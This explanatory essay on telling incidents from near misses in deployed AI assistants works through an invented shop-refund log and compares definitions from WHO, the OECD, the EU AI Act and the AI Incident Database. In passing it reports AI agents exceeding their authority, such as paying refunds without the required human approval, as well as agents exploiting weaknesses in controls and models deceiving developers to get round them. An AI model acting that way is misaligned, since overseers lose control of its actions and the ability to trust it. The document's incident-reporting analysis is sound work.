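# Incidents and near misses in deployed AI assistants: how to tell them apart and report them

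## What incidents, near misses and barriers are

An AI assistant is a program that answers people's questions and, increasingly, carries out tasks for them. It uses a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Shops, banks and airlines offer these assistants to the public, and the assistants sometimes fail. In the narrow sense, an *incident* is a failure whose result reached a user, an outsider, or a person who acted on it. A *near miss* is a failure that something stopped before its result reached anyone. People who run, regulate or study these systems agree that both kinds of event happen, but disagree on whether "incident" should cover both. The choice affects how safe an assistant looks in the records.

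### One refund request, followed to the end

Suppose an online headphone shop runs a support assistant that answers questions about orders and can issue refunds. The shop gives refunds for 30 days after delivery. Before launch, the shop's owner listed results the assistant must never produce, such as a refund to a customer who does not qualify or a leaked customer record. Each of these is an *unacceptable outcome*, a result that the operator (the business running the assistant) has ruled out in advance.

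A customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a £180 refund on headphones that arrived four months ago. The model reads her message and her order, then writes a draft reply and an instruction to refund the money. A permission check, ordinary software outside the model, compares the instruction with fixed rules on dates and amounts. A member of staff then approves or rejects the refund, because the shop requires human review of anything above £100. If both allow the refund, the payment system sends the money and the assistant sends its reply. The permission check and the reviewer are *barriers*, which the shop put in place to stop a sequence of events that is heading for an unacceptable outcome.

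Before the customer writes, the assistant is already working from last year's refund policy, when the shop still allowed refunds for six months. This may cause no problem for weeks, but the outdated policy is a *hazard*, a condition that could lead to an incident although no sequence of events has begun.

When she writes, the model may still tell her correctly that the window has closed, despite the stale policy, perhaps because her order page shows the current terms. The assistant has then handled a routine request correctly. If the shop has set up the model to refuse such requests, the model is also acting as a barrier, and the log will show a *blocked attempt*, which is a request or action that a barrier refused, whether or not it could have caused harm. It would be odd to call every blocked attempt a near miss, since many come from people who misremembered a date.

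More likely, the model follows the old policy and drafts the refund. If the permission check compares the delivery date with the 30-day rule and rejects the instruction, the shop has had a near miss, because a barrier stopped a sequence of events that was heading for an unacceptable outcome. It is also a near miss if the check lets the refund through and the reviewer catches it, even though the refund then needed only the reviewer's approval to be paid. The term "near miss" doesn't indicate how close the outcome was, so a useful log also records which barrier stopped the sequence and how many more barriers were behind it.

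If the reviewer approves, the money reaches her account and the shop has an incident. Getting the money back the next week repairs the incident but does not make it a near miss.

The timing of the reply also affects the classification. Suppose the assistant sends it before the check has run. The customer reads that £180 is on its way, but the check then stops the payment. She may already have ordered another pair, expecting the refund. The refund is a near miss, but the false promise is an incident if the owner had ruled out false promises too. People therefore have to say which outcome they mean before they can classify an event like this.

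### Reaching someone and harming them

Sorting failures by whether they reach the person at risk is a well-known practice in medicine. In the 2000s the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to give hospitals a common vocabulary for things that go wrong. Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues (2009), in *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety*, mention a survey that found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event". Their group, which drafted the classification for WHO, settled on 48 terms and defined a near miss as "an incident which did not reach the patient". WHO used the same wording in its *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) and, with one word changed, in its later guidance for hospitals, *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), which includes a diagram that divides incidents by whether they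 reached the patient.

The drafting group's terms give four steps, and these carry over to the shop almost unchanged.

| Step | The refund | WHO's term | WHO's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant works from an old refund policy | Reportable circumstance | Staff take a defibrillator to an emergency and find that it does not work, but nobody needs it |
| Stopped | The permission check or the reviewer rejects the payment | Near miss | Staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line and notice before the infusion starts |
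| Reached without harm | The customer gets the money, sees the mistake and sends it straight back | No harm incident | The blood goes in, but it is not incompatible |
| Reached with harm | The customer keeps the money and the shop bears the loss | Harmful incident | The wrong blood goes in and the patient dies of the reaction |

A failure can reach someone without harming them, because harm often depends on things outside the system that failed, such as whether the blood happens to suit the patient or whether the customer happens to be honest. The hospital's barriers failed just as completely in the harmless infusion as in the fatal one. Anyone checking whether the barriers work should treat the two as the same failure, even though a family or a court would not.

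The person an error reaches may also prevent the harm. *Patient Safety Definitions*, a briefing from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a nurse who hands a patient the wrong medicine. The patient recognises the mistake and refuses the medicine, and IHI counts this as an incident. If a nurse discovers the dispensing error before the medicine reaches the patient, IHI counts it as a near miss. The hospital did not put the patient there as a safeguard, and by the same reasoning, a customer who spots that the assistant's answer is wrong and ignores it has not acted as a barrier, because the answer had already reached her.

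WHO's scheme is simpler to apply in medicine because it concerns only one kind of person, the patient. Runciman and colleagues classify damage to the hospital, such as bad publicity, separately as an "organizational outcome". If we applied the scheme literally to the refund case, where the customer gains and the shop loses, we would count nobody as harmed. For AI assistants, "reach" has to cover users, third parties and decisions that someone acts on, and "harm" has to include the operator's losses.

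WHO uses "incident" more broadly than the narrow sense given above. Its classification treats a near miss as a kind of incident, because the term covers any event or circumstance that could have led to unnecessary harm. WHO's usage is not entirely consistent, though. The 2009 framework lists reportable circumstances among the incidents, then in the next sentence defines them as situations in which "no incident occurred". The 2020 guidance leaves reportable circumstances out of its diagram, while its glossary counts hazards as incidents. WHO's work therefore gives good support for the dividing line but little for any particular definition of "incident".

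A more practical problem with the wording is that knowing an event did not reach the patient doesn't tell a hospital why. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* objects that WHO's scheme cannot separate events that carried no risk of harm from events in which a timely intervention prevented harm, and cites schemes that can, such as the US medication-error index. This is a good reason to define a near miss by the barrier that stopped it. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* proposes a form with one entry for whether the event reached the patient and another for how it came to light (through a person, an alarm, the patient or chance). Chance should be a separate option. If the customer's refund failed only because the bank's systems were down that evening, no barrier worked, and the shop should not be reassured by the result.

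### Why several barriers can fail at once

A shop with two barriers should be careful about assuming it is doubly safe, because both can fail at once. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) describes hazardous systems as having many layers of defence, some engineered, some dependent on people and some on procedures. The shop has all three: the permission check is software, the reviewer is a person, and the rule that sends refunds above £100 to the reviewer is a procedure. Reason compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, because the next slice is solid at that point. Damage occurs when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them.

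Reason gives two sources for the holes. *Active failures* are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the reviewer who approves the refund at the end of a shift without opening the order. *Latent conditions*, such as the old policy document or an understaffed review desk, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and people who write procedures. They can exist for years without causing harm. Reason argues that the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee, but an organisation can find and repair latent conditions before anything bad happens. In terms of the four steps, a latent condition is a hazard, and people often first notice it through a near miss.

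The holes in different slices may also have a common cause. PSNet's *Swiss cheese model*, an entry on a US health agency's patient-safety site, warns that protections in health care often fail together, more often than they would if their weak points were independent. The same could easily happen in the shop. If the permission check and the reviewer's screen both take the delivery date from one order record, a single wrong date defeats both, so the two barriers work more like one. Each barrier's *catch rate*, the share of harmful attempts it stops, is therefore a poor guide to how well the whole system works.

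Reason's model fits AI assistants less well in two ways. First, it ends in harm. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the hazard as reaching the patient and causing harm in a single step once the holes line up, so the model does not cover an outcome that occurs but hurts nobody. Second, it emphasises chance over deliberate action. Some customers will deliberately seek refunds they are not owed, and the assistant itself may do things that no one asked for. In October 2026 three US agencies published advice on incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. According to National Law Review's summary, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Holes will line up more often when a person or an agent is searching for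 them than when they move at random. The model is still useful for explaining what a barrier is, but it does not predict how often barriers fail.

### Three definitions of "incident"

People who accept all four steps can still disagree about what counts as an incident. Under the *outcome-based definition*, an event is an incident only if an unacceptable outcome occurred. The *broad definition* covers near misses as well as realised harm. Under the *boundary-based definition*, crossing a set limit is itself an incident, regardless of what harm followed.

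Definitions similar to all three are in current use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that those of the European Union's AI Act and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development are based on realised harm. These are stricter than the outcome-based definition because they exclude outcomes that cause no harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, uses a broader definition that includes "near harm" events.

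The October 2026 advice on AI agents takes the boundary-based view. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it with two security bodies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advice concerns "SI control incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order told US agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. According to National Law Review, such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition does not require harm. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The practices are voluntary and mainly address training and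 evaluation, though they can apply to assistants in public use. NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a set of slides with proposed categories, had instead defined "AI-induced incidents" by harm from the use or failure of AI.

The choice of definition affects the count, so a monthly incident figure means very little unless the shop states which definition it used. Suppose that in one month the shop pays one ineligible refund because the model followed the old policy and the reviewer approved the payment. The reviewer catches six other such refunds before they are paid. The assistant also pays two refunds to customers who qualify, without waiting for the human approval that the shop requires. The outcome-based definition yields one incident, the broad definition seven, and the boundary-based definition two. Those two are not among the seven, because the customers were owed the money and the assistant's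 only error was exceeding its authority.

Organisations then tend to investigate what they count. Sidhu and colleagues argue that the definition affects what organisations monitor, report, classify and investigate. Six catches in a month suggest an upstream problem, in this case the stale policy, and a manager who sees only "incidents: 1" may never look for it. But a shop can keep "incident" for outcomes that occurred and still examine every near miss, as long as it logs them and assigns someone to read the log.

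The definition can also affect who hears about a failure. The EU AI Act requires reporting of "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues note do not include near misses. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most capable models, does cover some events before any harm occurs, including certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls. A £180 refund is far too small to fall under either law. Neither law defines the word "incident" on its own, so the shop has to decide what the word means in its records and what it should tell its staff, customers and payment provider.

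## The case for counting only outcomes that arrive

The main attraction of the outcome-based definition, which counts only unacceptable outcomes that reached someone as incidents, is that an outsider can check the result. If the shop records that it paid £180 to a customer who did not qualify, its bank statement shows the payment and the order record shows the delivery date. A near miss is harder to check because it depends on what would have happened. When the permission check rejects a refund, somebody has to judge whether the money would otherwise have been paid, since the reviewer might also have stopped it, and two honest people can read the same log and disagree.

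The count also comes closer to measuring what people suffered. A customer or regulator who asks how the assistant is doing mostly wants to know how many people lost money, got a false answer or had their details leaked. Adding six near misses to one wrong payment gives a total of seven, which overstates how many people were affected. But the count depends on the owner's list of unacceptable outcomes. An owner who leaves false promises off the list will never record one as an incident, however many customers complain. An outcome can also reach someone without hurting them, so the shop needs to record harm separately.

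A third argument is that a broad count can discourage better safeguards. Suppose the model drafts ten ineligible refunds every month. The old permission check stops four, and staff later discover only two of the six that the shop pays. The shop then installs a better check that stops nine, and staff discover the one it misses. Wrong payments fall from six to one, and the outcome-based count falls from two to one. But the broad count, which includes both catches and known payments, rises from six to ten because the new check catches failures that used to go unnoticed. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping the broad count low would have a reason to keep the old check.

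Under this rule, a better filter doesn't make the shop look worse, but better auditing still can. If staff had gone back through the old payments, they would have found six incidents instead of two. A filter that is stricter but no more accurate can also create incidents by refusing refunds that the shop owes.

### A procedure for sorting events

An outcome is easy to check only if an organization sets its rules for what counts before it knows how an event will reflect on it. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two public collections of AI failures, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They argue that people classify events differently by hand, depending on their experience and understanding. They infer this from how the collections work and did not test it by having several people sort the same events, so the size of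 the problem is unclear. Their examples are persuasive, though. The AIAAIC Repository lists a case in which scientific journals published papers with AI-written introductions, which does not meet the OECD definition they cite.

A shop can avoid much of this trouble by taking the same six steps every time.

1. List the unacceptable outcomes before launch. The headphone shop has four: a refund to a customer who does not qualify, one customer's details in front of another, a false statement about the shop's terms, and a refusal to a customer who qualifies for a refund.
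2. Fix the point at which each outcome counts as having arrived. A refund arrives when the money reaches the customer's account, and leaked details arrive when the other person can see them. A false statement or a wrongful refusal arrives when the customer receives the reply. Without this step, staff can argue afterwards that a payment they reversed the next day never really happened.
3. Trace the sequence in the logs, from the customer's message through the model's draft and each barrier to whatever left the system. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping organisational records as well as technical ones, which for the shop means noting which refund policy the assistant was reading and who was on the review desk. Staff should copy the logs before anyone repairs the assistant. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns the reporting of serious incidents,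 warns that changes to log files can prevent investigators from reconstructing what happened.
4. Name the barrier that stopped the sequence, or record that none did. If the cause was luck, the entry should say so.
5. Assign a class and a confidence level. There is a precedent in a scheme for classifying the technical causes of AI failures, which Sidhu and colleagues describe and which marks each label as "known" or "potential". The shop can write "confirmed" when evidence from outside the assistant, such as a bank record, agrees with the log, and "probable" when the log is the only evidence.
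6. Reclassify when new facts arrive, and keep the old class and its date beside the new one.

The shop also needs a rule for counting repeats. If the stale refund policy leads to wrong payments to ten customers, the shop could record one incident or ten. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsettled question. Someone who counts outcomes should record ten, because each wrong payment is a separate outcome, and list the same cause for all ten so that staff can see there is only one thing to fix.

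### Eight entries from the shop's log

These eight entries are invented and all come from one month. A real log would have five more columns on the left, including times and order numbers.

| Entry | What happened | What stopped it | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model drafts a £180 refund on headphones that arrived four months ago, and the permission check rejects it | Permission check | Near miss | Confirmed |
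| 2 | The model drafts a £65 refund on an order that is too old. The order record shows the wrong delivery date, so the check allows it and the shop pays | Nothing | Incident | Confirmed |
| 3 | A customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery, and the model correctly refuses | The model | Blocked attempt | Confirmed |
| 4 | An employee finds last year's refund policy among the assistant's documents before any customer has asked about refunds | No sequence had begun | Hazard | Confirmed |
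| 5 | The assistant tells a customer that she can return opened earphones, which the terms forbid. She does not reply | Nothing | Incident | Probable |
| 6 | The model puts another customer's address in a draft reply, and a privacy filter deletes the draft | Privacy filter | Near miss | Probable |
| 7 | The check misreads a date and rejects a £40 refund that the shop owes. The assistant tells the customer he is too late, and he complains | Nothing | Incident, following a false block | Confirmed |
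| 8 | The check and the reviewer both allow an ineligible £150 refund, but the bank's systems are down and the payment request expires | Chance | Neither incident nor near miss | Confirmed |

The month had three incidents and two near misses. In entry 2, only one barrier had to fail, because the refund was too small to go to the reviewer. Entry 5 counts as an incident because the false statement reached the customer, although nobody knows whether she lost anything as a result. In entry 7, the barrier itself caused the unacceptable outcome with a *false block*, a legitimate request that a barrier refuses by mistake. It became an incident when the customer received the refusal.

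Entry 8, the bank outage, fits neither class. Both barriers failed, which makes it more worrying than entry 1, where the first barrier worked. A sensible team would investigate entry 8 as urgently as a wrong payment.

Two weeks later, a customer forwards the transcript that the shop emails after each chat, and it contains a stranger's address. The privacy filter had deleted the draft from the chat window but not from the transcript. Staff reclassify entry 6 as a confirmed incident, so the month now has four incidents and one near miss. The outcome-based count therefore depends on what the shop has found out so far, so any figure it publishes should carry the date staff compiled it.

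No one would have found entry 6 or entry 7 from the logs alone, because in both cases the software recorded that a barrier had worked. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were failures of large computing services, so the percentage may not apply to wrong answers from a shop's assistant. Still, a shop that wants an accurate count needs an easy way for customers to complain and someone to check the complaints against the log.

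### A false answer that reached a decision

Entries like number 5 can look trivial until a customer acts on the answer. The best-documented example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's support chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked flights there and back. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline would not refund the difference. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

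Under the shop's procedure, the unacceptable outcome is a false statement about the company's terms. It arrived on 11 November 2022, when Moffatt read the chatbot's reply, and it affected Moffatt's decision to book the first flight that day. On 8 February 2023, after Moffatt had sent in a screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The incident therefore occurred almost three months before the airline's staff acknowledged the error.

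No barrier stood between the chatbot's answer and the customer. The reply contained a link to a page with the correct policy, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information there. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The same reasoning applies to the incident log. A correct page that a customer might read does not stop a false answer from reaching them, so the link would not have justified logging this as a near miss.

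The tribunal was deciding who should pay, so its ruling does not endorse any definition of "incident". It does show that an outsider can establish an outcome from limited evidence. A screenshot, two bookings and some emails were enough, even though Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. Nobody outside the airline could have worked out from the same evidence how many other false answers its barriers had stopped.

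Moffatt also telephoned the airline on 11 November to ask about the size of the discount, and there is no evidence that the employee mentioned claims after travel. If the employee had corrected the chatbot's answer before Moffatt booked anything, the classification would have depended on which outcomes the airline had listed as ones to prevent. If the list included false statements to customers, the airline would still have had an incident. If it included only bookings made on false terms, the employee would have been the barrier and the event would have been a near miss. An organisation that has not decided beforehand when an outcome counts as having arrived will be tempted to call such an event a near miss.

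### How the OECD separates incidents from hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that produces shared definitions for its members, has drawn a similar line for AI of every kind. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an "AI incident" as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

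- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An "AI hazard" has almost the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. Each term has a more severe version. A serious AI incident involves, for example, a death or serious harm to property. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

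Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, since a near miss could have led to an incident. Their "hazard" is therefore much wider than the shop's. It covers both the old policy document in entry 4, where no one had yet asked for money, and the rejected refund in entry 1, where the model had already drafted the payment. A shop that used only the OECD's two terms would lose that distinction, which is one reason to record the barrier as well as the class.

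The scheme is also broader than it may look, because financial harm counts as harm to property, organisations can suffer it, and the definition sets no minimum amount. The £65 payment in entry 2 and the £40 refusal in entry 7 are therefore both AI incidents. The leaked address in entry 6 probably qualifies too, as a violation of privacy. The false statement about earphones is only a hazard until the customer loses something because of it. After the correction to entry 6, the shop counts four incidents, compared with three under the OECD's definition.

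The OECD had other definitions to choose from. In preparation for the 2024 paper, Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) surveyed standards and laws from many fields in *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*. Nearly all the definitions of an incident were based on harm, whether actual, potential or both. In technical standards, "incident" usually meant an unexpected event that might or might not cause harm. A guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission, for instance, uses "accident" for an incident that caused harm and "near miss occurrence" for one that did not. The survey therefore doesn't show that the outcome-based definition is normal usage, and the technical standards, if anything, suggest that it isn't.

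The survey records why the OECD's expert group stopped treating near misses as a separate category. The group's scale originally ran from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident. The experts later folded near misses into hazards because they found it hard to determine objectively when an event had come close to causing an incident. The same difficulty makes it attractive to count outcomes. Someone still has to decide whether an event "could plausibly" have led to harm, but that judgement no longer affects the number of incidents.

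An earlier OECD draft also used "near miss" in nearly the opposite sense to the shop's log. The draft applied the term to events in which harm was avoided "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures", such as a self-driving car that fails to stop at a junction and hits nobody by chance. Under that definition, the bank outage in entry 8 is a near miss and the refund that the permission check rejected in entry 1 is not. Anyone comparing near-miss figures from two organisations needs to know which meaning each one used.

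### "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act

The European Union made a similar choice when it narrowed its definition of a "serious incident" in the AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered incidents that lead to certain harms and those that "might have led or might lead" to them, which would have included near misses. In the final Act, Article 3(49) covers only "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of four results: a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of Union law intended to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

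The European Commission's draft guidance reads the clause on fundamental rights narrowly, even though the word "serious" does not appear in it. Companies would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. The Commission says that focusing on serious incidents filters out information that calls for no action from authorities. The limit on how much a regulator can usefully read is a good reason to keep near misses out of a mandatory report, but it does not justify leaving them out of a company's own log.

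The Act also only partly supports the outcome-based definition. The Commission's examples of incidents or malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour, none of which has to harm anyone. On that reading, an incident is something that goes wrong with the system, and realised harm makes it serious. So the Act uses an outcome-based threshold for reporting, but its term "incident" also covers events that cause no harm.

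The guidance is more useful on how to connect a failure to its result. An incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Causation can be indirect, with a person's decision coming between the two. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system analyses a medical image wrongly, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient suffers as a result. If the doctor had noticed the error in time, the patient would not have suffered and there would have been no serious incident.

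This test weakens the claim that outcomes can simply be checked. It is easy to establish that a customer booked a flight, but deciding whether the chatbot's answer led to the booking requires a judgement about what the customer would otherwise have done. The Civil Resolution Tribunal had to make that judgement, and accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. Counting outcomes reduces the guesswork, since at least the outcome is known, but does not eliminate it.

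### Learning before anyone is hurt

One objection is that a shop that counts only outcomes will learn of a problem only after someone has lost money, even if its reviewer has been catching bad refunds for weeks. The delay would lose the shop a few hundred pounds, but a similar delay in a hospital could kill a patient.

When incidents are rare, it would take the owner a long time to tell from incidents alone whether a repair had worked. Suppose one refund request in 500 ends in a wrong payment, and the shop handles 500 requests a month. If the requests are independent, the chance of a month without any incident is 0.998^500, or about 37%, even if nothing about the assistant has changed.

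Supporters of the outcome-based view usually reply that the shop should keep a second register for near misses. Participants in the OECD's workshops took much the same position. According to Perset and colleagues, they agreed that it was important to capture events in which an AI system "nearly caused" harm, but thought that these belonged in a separate tier. The second register needs someone to read it and rules for when to act. The shop might decide that three catches with the same cause in one week call for the same investigation as a wrong payment. It might also review within a day anything stopped only by the last barrier or by luck.

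This answers the objection if the second register exists and somebody reads it, which is a large assumption in AI. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries build near-miss surveillance into how they detect problems, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A company short of staff will probably maintain the register that its customers and regulators ask about and neglect the near-miss register. Calling near misses "incidents" might make them harder to neglect, but the company would still need staff to investigate them.

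Supporters of the broad and outcome-based definitions can keep the same data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, adopts the broad definition but still divides incidents into "harm events" and "near misses". An organization with a well-kept register for each could produce the same record by putting both under one heading. It would then lose very little learning by using the outcome-based definition, but only as long as it keeps up the near-miss register.

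## The case for calling near misses incidents too

The same failure can injure someone one day and nobody the next. The broad definition counts both events as incidents because the people who repair the system need to know about both. In December 2016, for example, on the day Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco, a taxi's camera filmed what appeared to be one of these cars running a red light. According to Business Insider's *Video shows a self-driving Uber running a red light*, the taxi had already been stopped for a few seconds when the Uber rolled through the junction. A pedestrian was stepping into the crosswalk at the time, but the car hit nobody.

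That depended largely on the pedestrian's timing, since the car would presumably have run the red light whoever was in its path. In *AI Incidents*, a proposal by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for mandatory reporting, Dixon and Frase (2025) argue that near misses resemble incidents in everything except the outcome. Recording them can therefore help regulators spot new risks early and learn what prevented the harm, which reports of injuries alone will rarely show. The argument is weaker when a near miss doesn't closely resemble the incidents that cause harm. A car that runs a red light at an empty junction has the same fault as one that does so at a busy junction, but a crude refund request that the first check rejects may have little in common with the failures that get past every check.

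### Reporting before the facts are clear

Uber at first blamed the person monitoring the car and suspended them. About two months later, in February, Fortune (2017) cited a New York Times report that the cars' mapping program had failed to recognise at least six red lights. Uber's first account included no AI failure, so anyone who waited for the facts would have had nothing to record until then.

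Harm can be as hard to establish as cause. CSET's annotators reviewed 100 entries in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, they found harm in 41 and a near miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44. It is unclear how a strict outcome-based rule would classify those 44. The entries rely mainly on press reports, but the headphone shop should do better because it has its own logs and bank statements. Still, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) warn in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some uncertainty would remain even if the law forced companies to report. Logs can be incomplete or lost, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

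Supporters also expect people to report more when they don't have to prove harm first. The AI Incident Database has invited the public to submit any event they are unsure about. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) argue in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that if a country penalised companies for failing to disclose incidents, a category that does not presume an event is an incident would encourage companies to disclose first and classify the event later.

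This is reasoning about incentives, and they give no figures for how many more reports would arrive. It also supports only a low threshold for reporting, whatever the shop calls the reports, and not the broad definition of "incident". The category they have in mind ranks below "incident", so it encourages people to report by letting them do so without calling the event an incident. An employee at the shop may be happier to log a rejected refund as a near miss than as an incident with their team's name on it.

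### What the AI Incident Database counts

The AI Incident Database has covered harms and near harms since its public launch in November 2020. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system played an important part. The word "alleged" lets editors record what a source claims without ruling on whether it is true. To decide whether the AI system played an important part, they ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system.

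An event counts as "near harm" if the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something independent of the system prevented the harm. One example is a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

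In the shop's log, this rule has much the same effect as the OECD's early draft. The bank outage in entry 8 would probably be near harm, but the refund that the permission check rejected in entry 1 would not. It is less clear whether the reviewer's catches would be. The guide counts it as near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a voice, but that employee has no connection with the scammer's system. The shop's reviewer is part of the process that issues refunds, and the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so the reviewer may count as part of the system. If so, the shop could catch a hundred bad refunds a month without any near harm. The database's practice gives little support for counting every catch as an incident.

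Events that fall short of the definition may still go into a separate class called "issues", which covers harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". By 2022 the editors had a backlog of such reports and no way to index them. In a blog post about the change, McGregor and colleagues cite research showing that small alterations to street signs can fool machine-learning systems. This was not an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The shop's outdated refund policy in entry 4 would be an issue for the same reason. The false statement about earphones in entry 5 would usually be an issue too, unless the guide's editors dismissed it as an ordinary product error. The shop logged it as an incident because it had reached a customer. The database's definition is therefore broader than the shop's in one way and stricter in another.

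The database has a third class, "variant", for a repeat that involves the same AI system as an incident already on record and has similar causes and harms. If the shop's old policy led to ten wrong payments, the editors could record one incident and nine variants. Under the numbering that McGregor and colleagues proposed, each variant would have its own number after the incident's. They introduced the class because editors could not keep up if they had to index every repeat by hand. Grouping repeats also makes their common cause easier to see, but the number of incidents no longer matches the number of times something went wrong.

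Paeth and colleagues planned to align the database's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", which they expected to become the more common term. Two years later, this does not seem to have happened. The October 2026 guide describes an issue as a hazard, vulnerability or recurring concern without a qualifying event, but it still uses the term "issue", and its list of changes does not mention the OECD. The OECD's tracker, which Paeth and colleagues knew as the AI Incidents Monitor, now has "hazards" in its name, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

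A new name alone would not have aligned the database with the OECD's scheme, because the OECD classes near misses as hazards and the database classes near harm as incidents. Uber's red light would still be an incident in the database and a hazard under the OECD's scheme. To align the two, the editors would have to move every near-harm event out of the incident class, which would mean giving up the broad definition.

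### One heading with two classes

Dixon and Frase are often closer to the outcome-based view than their use of "incident" suggests. They adopt the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm, and define a near miss separately. They then use "AI incident" for both, which they say is for brevity. Their proposed form separates incidents from near misses in its first field. Another field covers existing safeguards, where the shop could name the barrier that worked.

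Dixon and Frase define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because something intercepted it. Entries 1 and 8 in the shop's log would both qualify, so this definition is wider than the shop's and the database's. Unlike the OECD, Dixon and Frase also separate near misses from hazards. They regard a hazard as an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event, and think voluntary reporting suits hazards better.

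### Nine categories of medication error

Hospitals have put harm and near misses under one heading, as separate categories, for much longer. In 1996 a US body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), saw a need for a standard way to classify medication errors. Its index sorts them by whether the error reached the patient and how much harm it did. The index has nine categories in four groups: no error (A), error without harm (B to D), error with harm (E to H) and death (I).

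Staff choose a category by answering the questions in NCC MERP's flow chart, first on whether an error occurred and whether it reached the patient, then on the harm. The table below summarises the categories and gives an equivalent for the shop, with entry numbers for events from its log.

| Category | Medication error | Equivalent for the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | Last year's refund policy is among the assistant's documents (entry 4) |
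| B | An error occurs but does not reach the patient | The permission check rejects a £180 refund (entry 1) |
| C | The error reaches the patient and does no harm | A customer reads that she can return opened earphones and does nothing about it (entry 5) |
| D | The error reaches the patient, who needs monitoring or treatment to prevent harm | A customer receives a stranger's address, and staff ask him to delete it and watch the stranger's account (entry 6) |
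| E | Temporary harm | The assistant refuses a £40 refund that the shop owes, and the shop pays after a complaint (entry 7) |
| F | Temporary harm that requires a hospital stay | The assistant misstates the refund terms, and the customer recovers his money only by going to a tribunal |
| G | Permanent harm | The shop pays an ineligible £65 refund and never gets the money back (entry 2) |
| H | The patient needs treatment to stay alive | The assistant says a swollen headphone battery is safe to charge, and paramedics have to resuscitate the customer after a fire |
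| I | The error may have contributed to a death | The customer dies in the fire |

The first three categories fit the shop easily. Category B's one weakness is that it also includes entry 8, the bank outage. The index records how far an error went but not what stopped it, so the shop still needs a separate column for the barrier.

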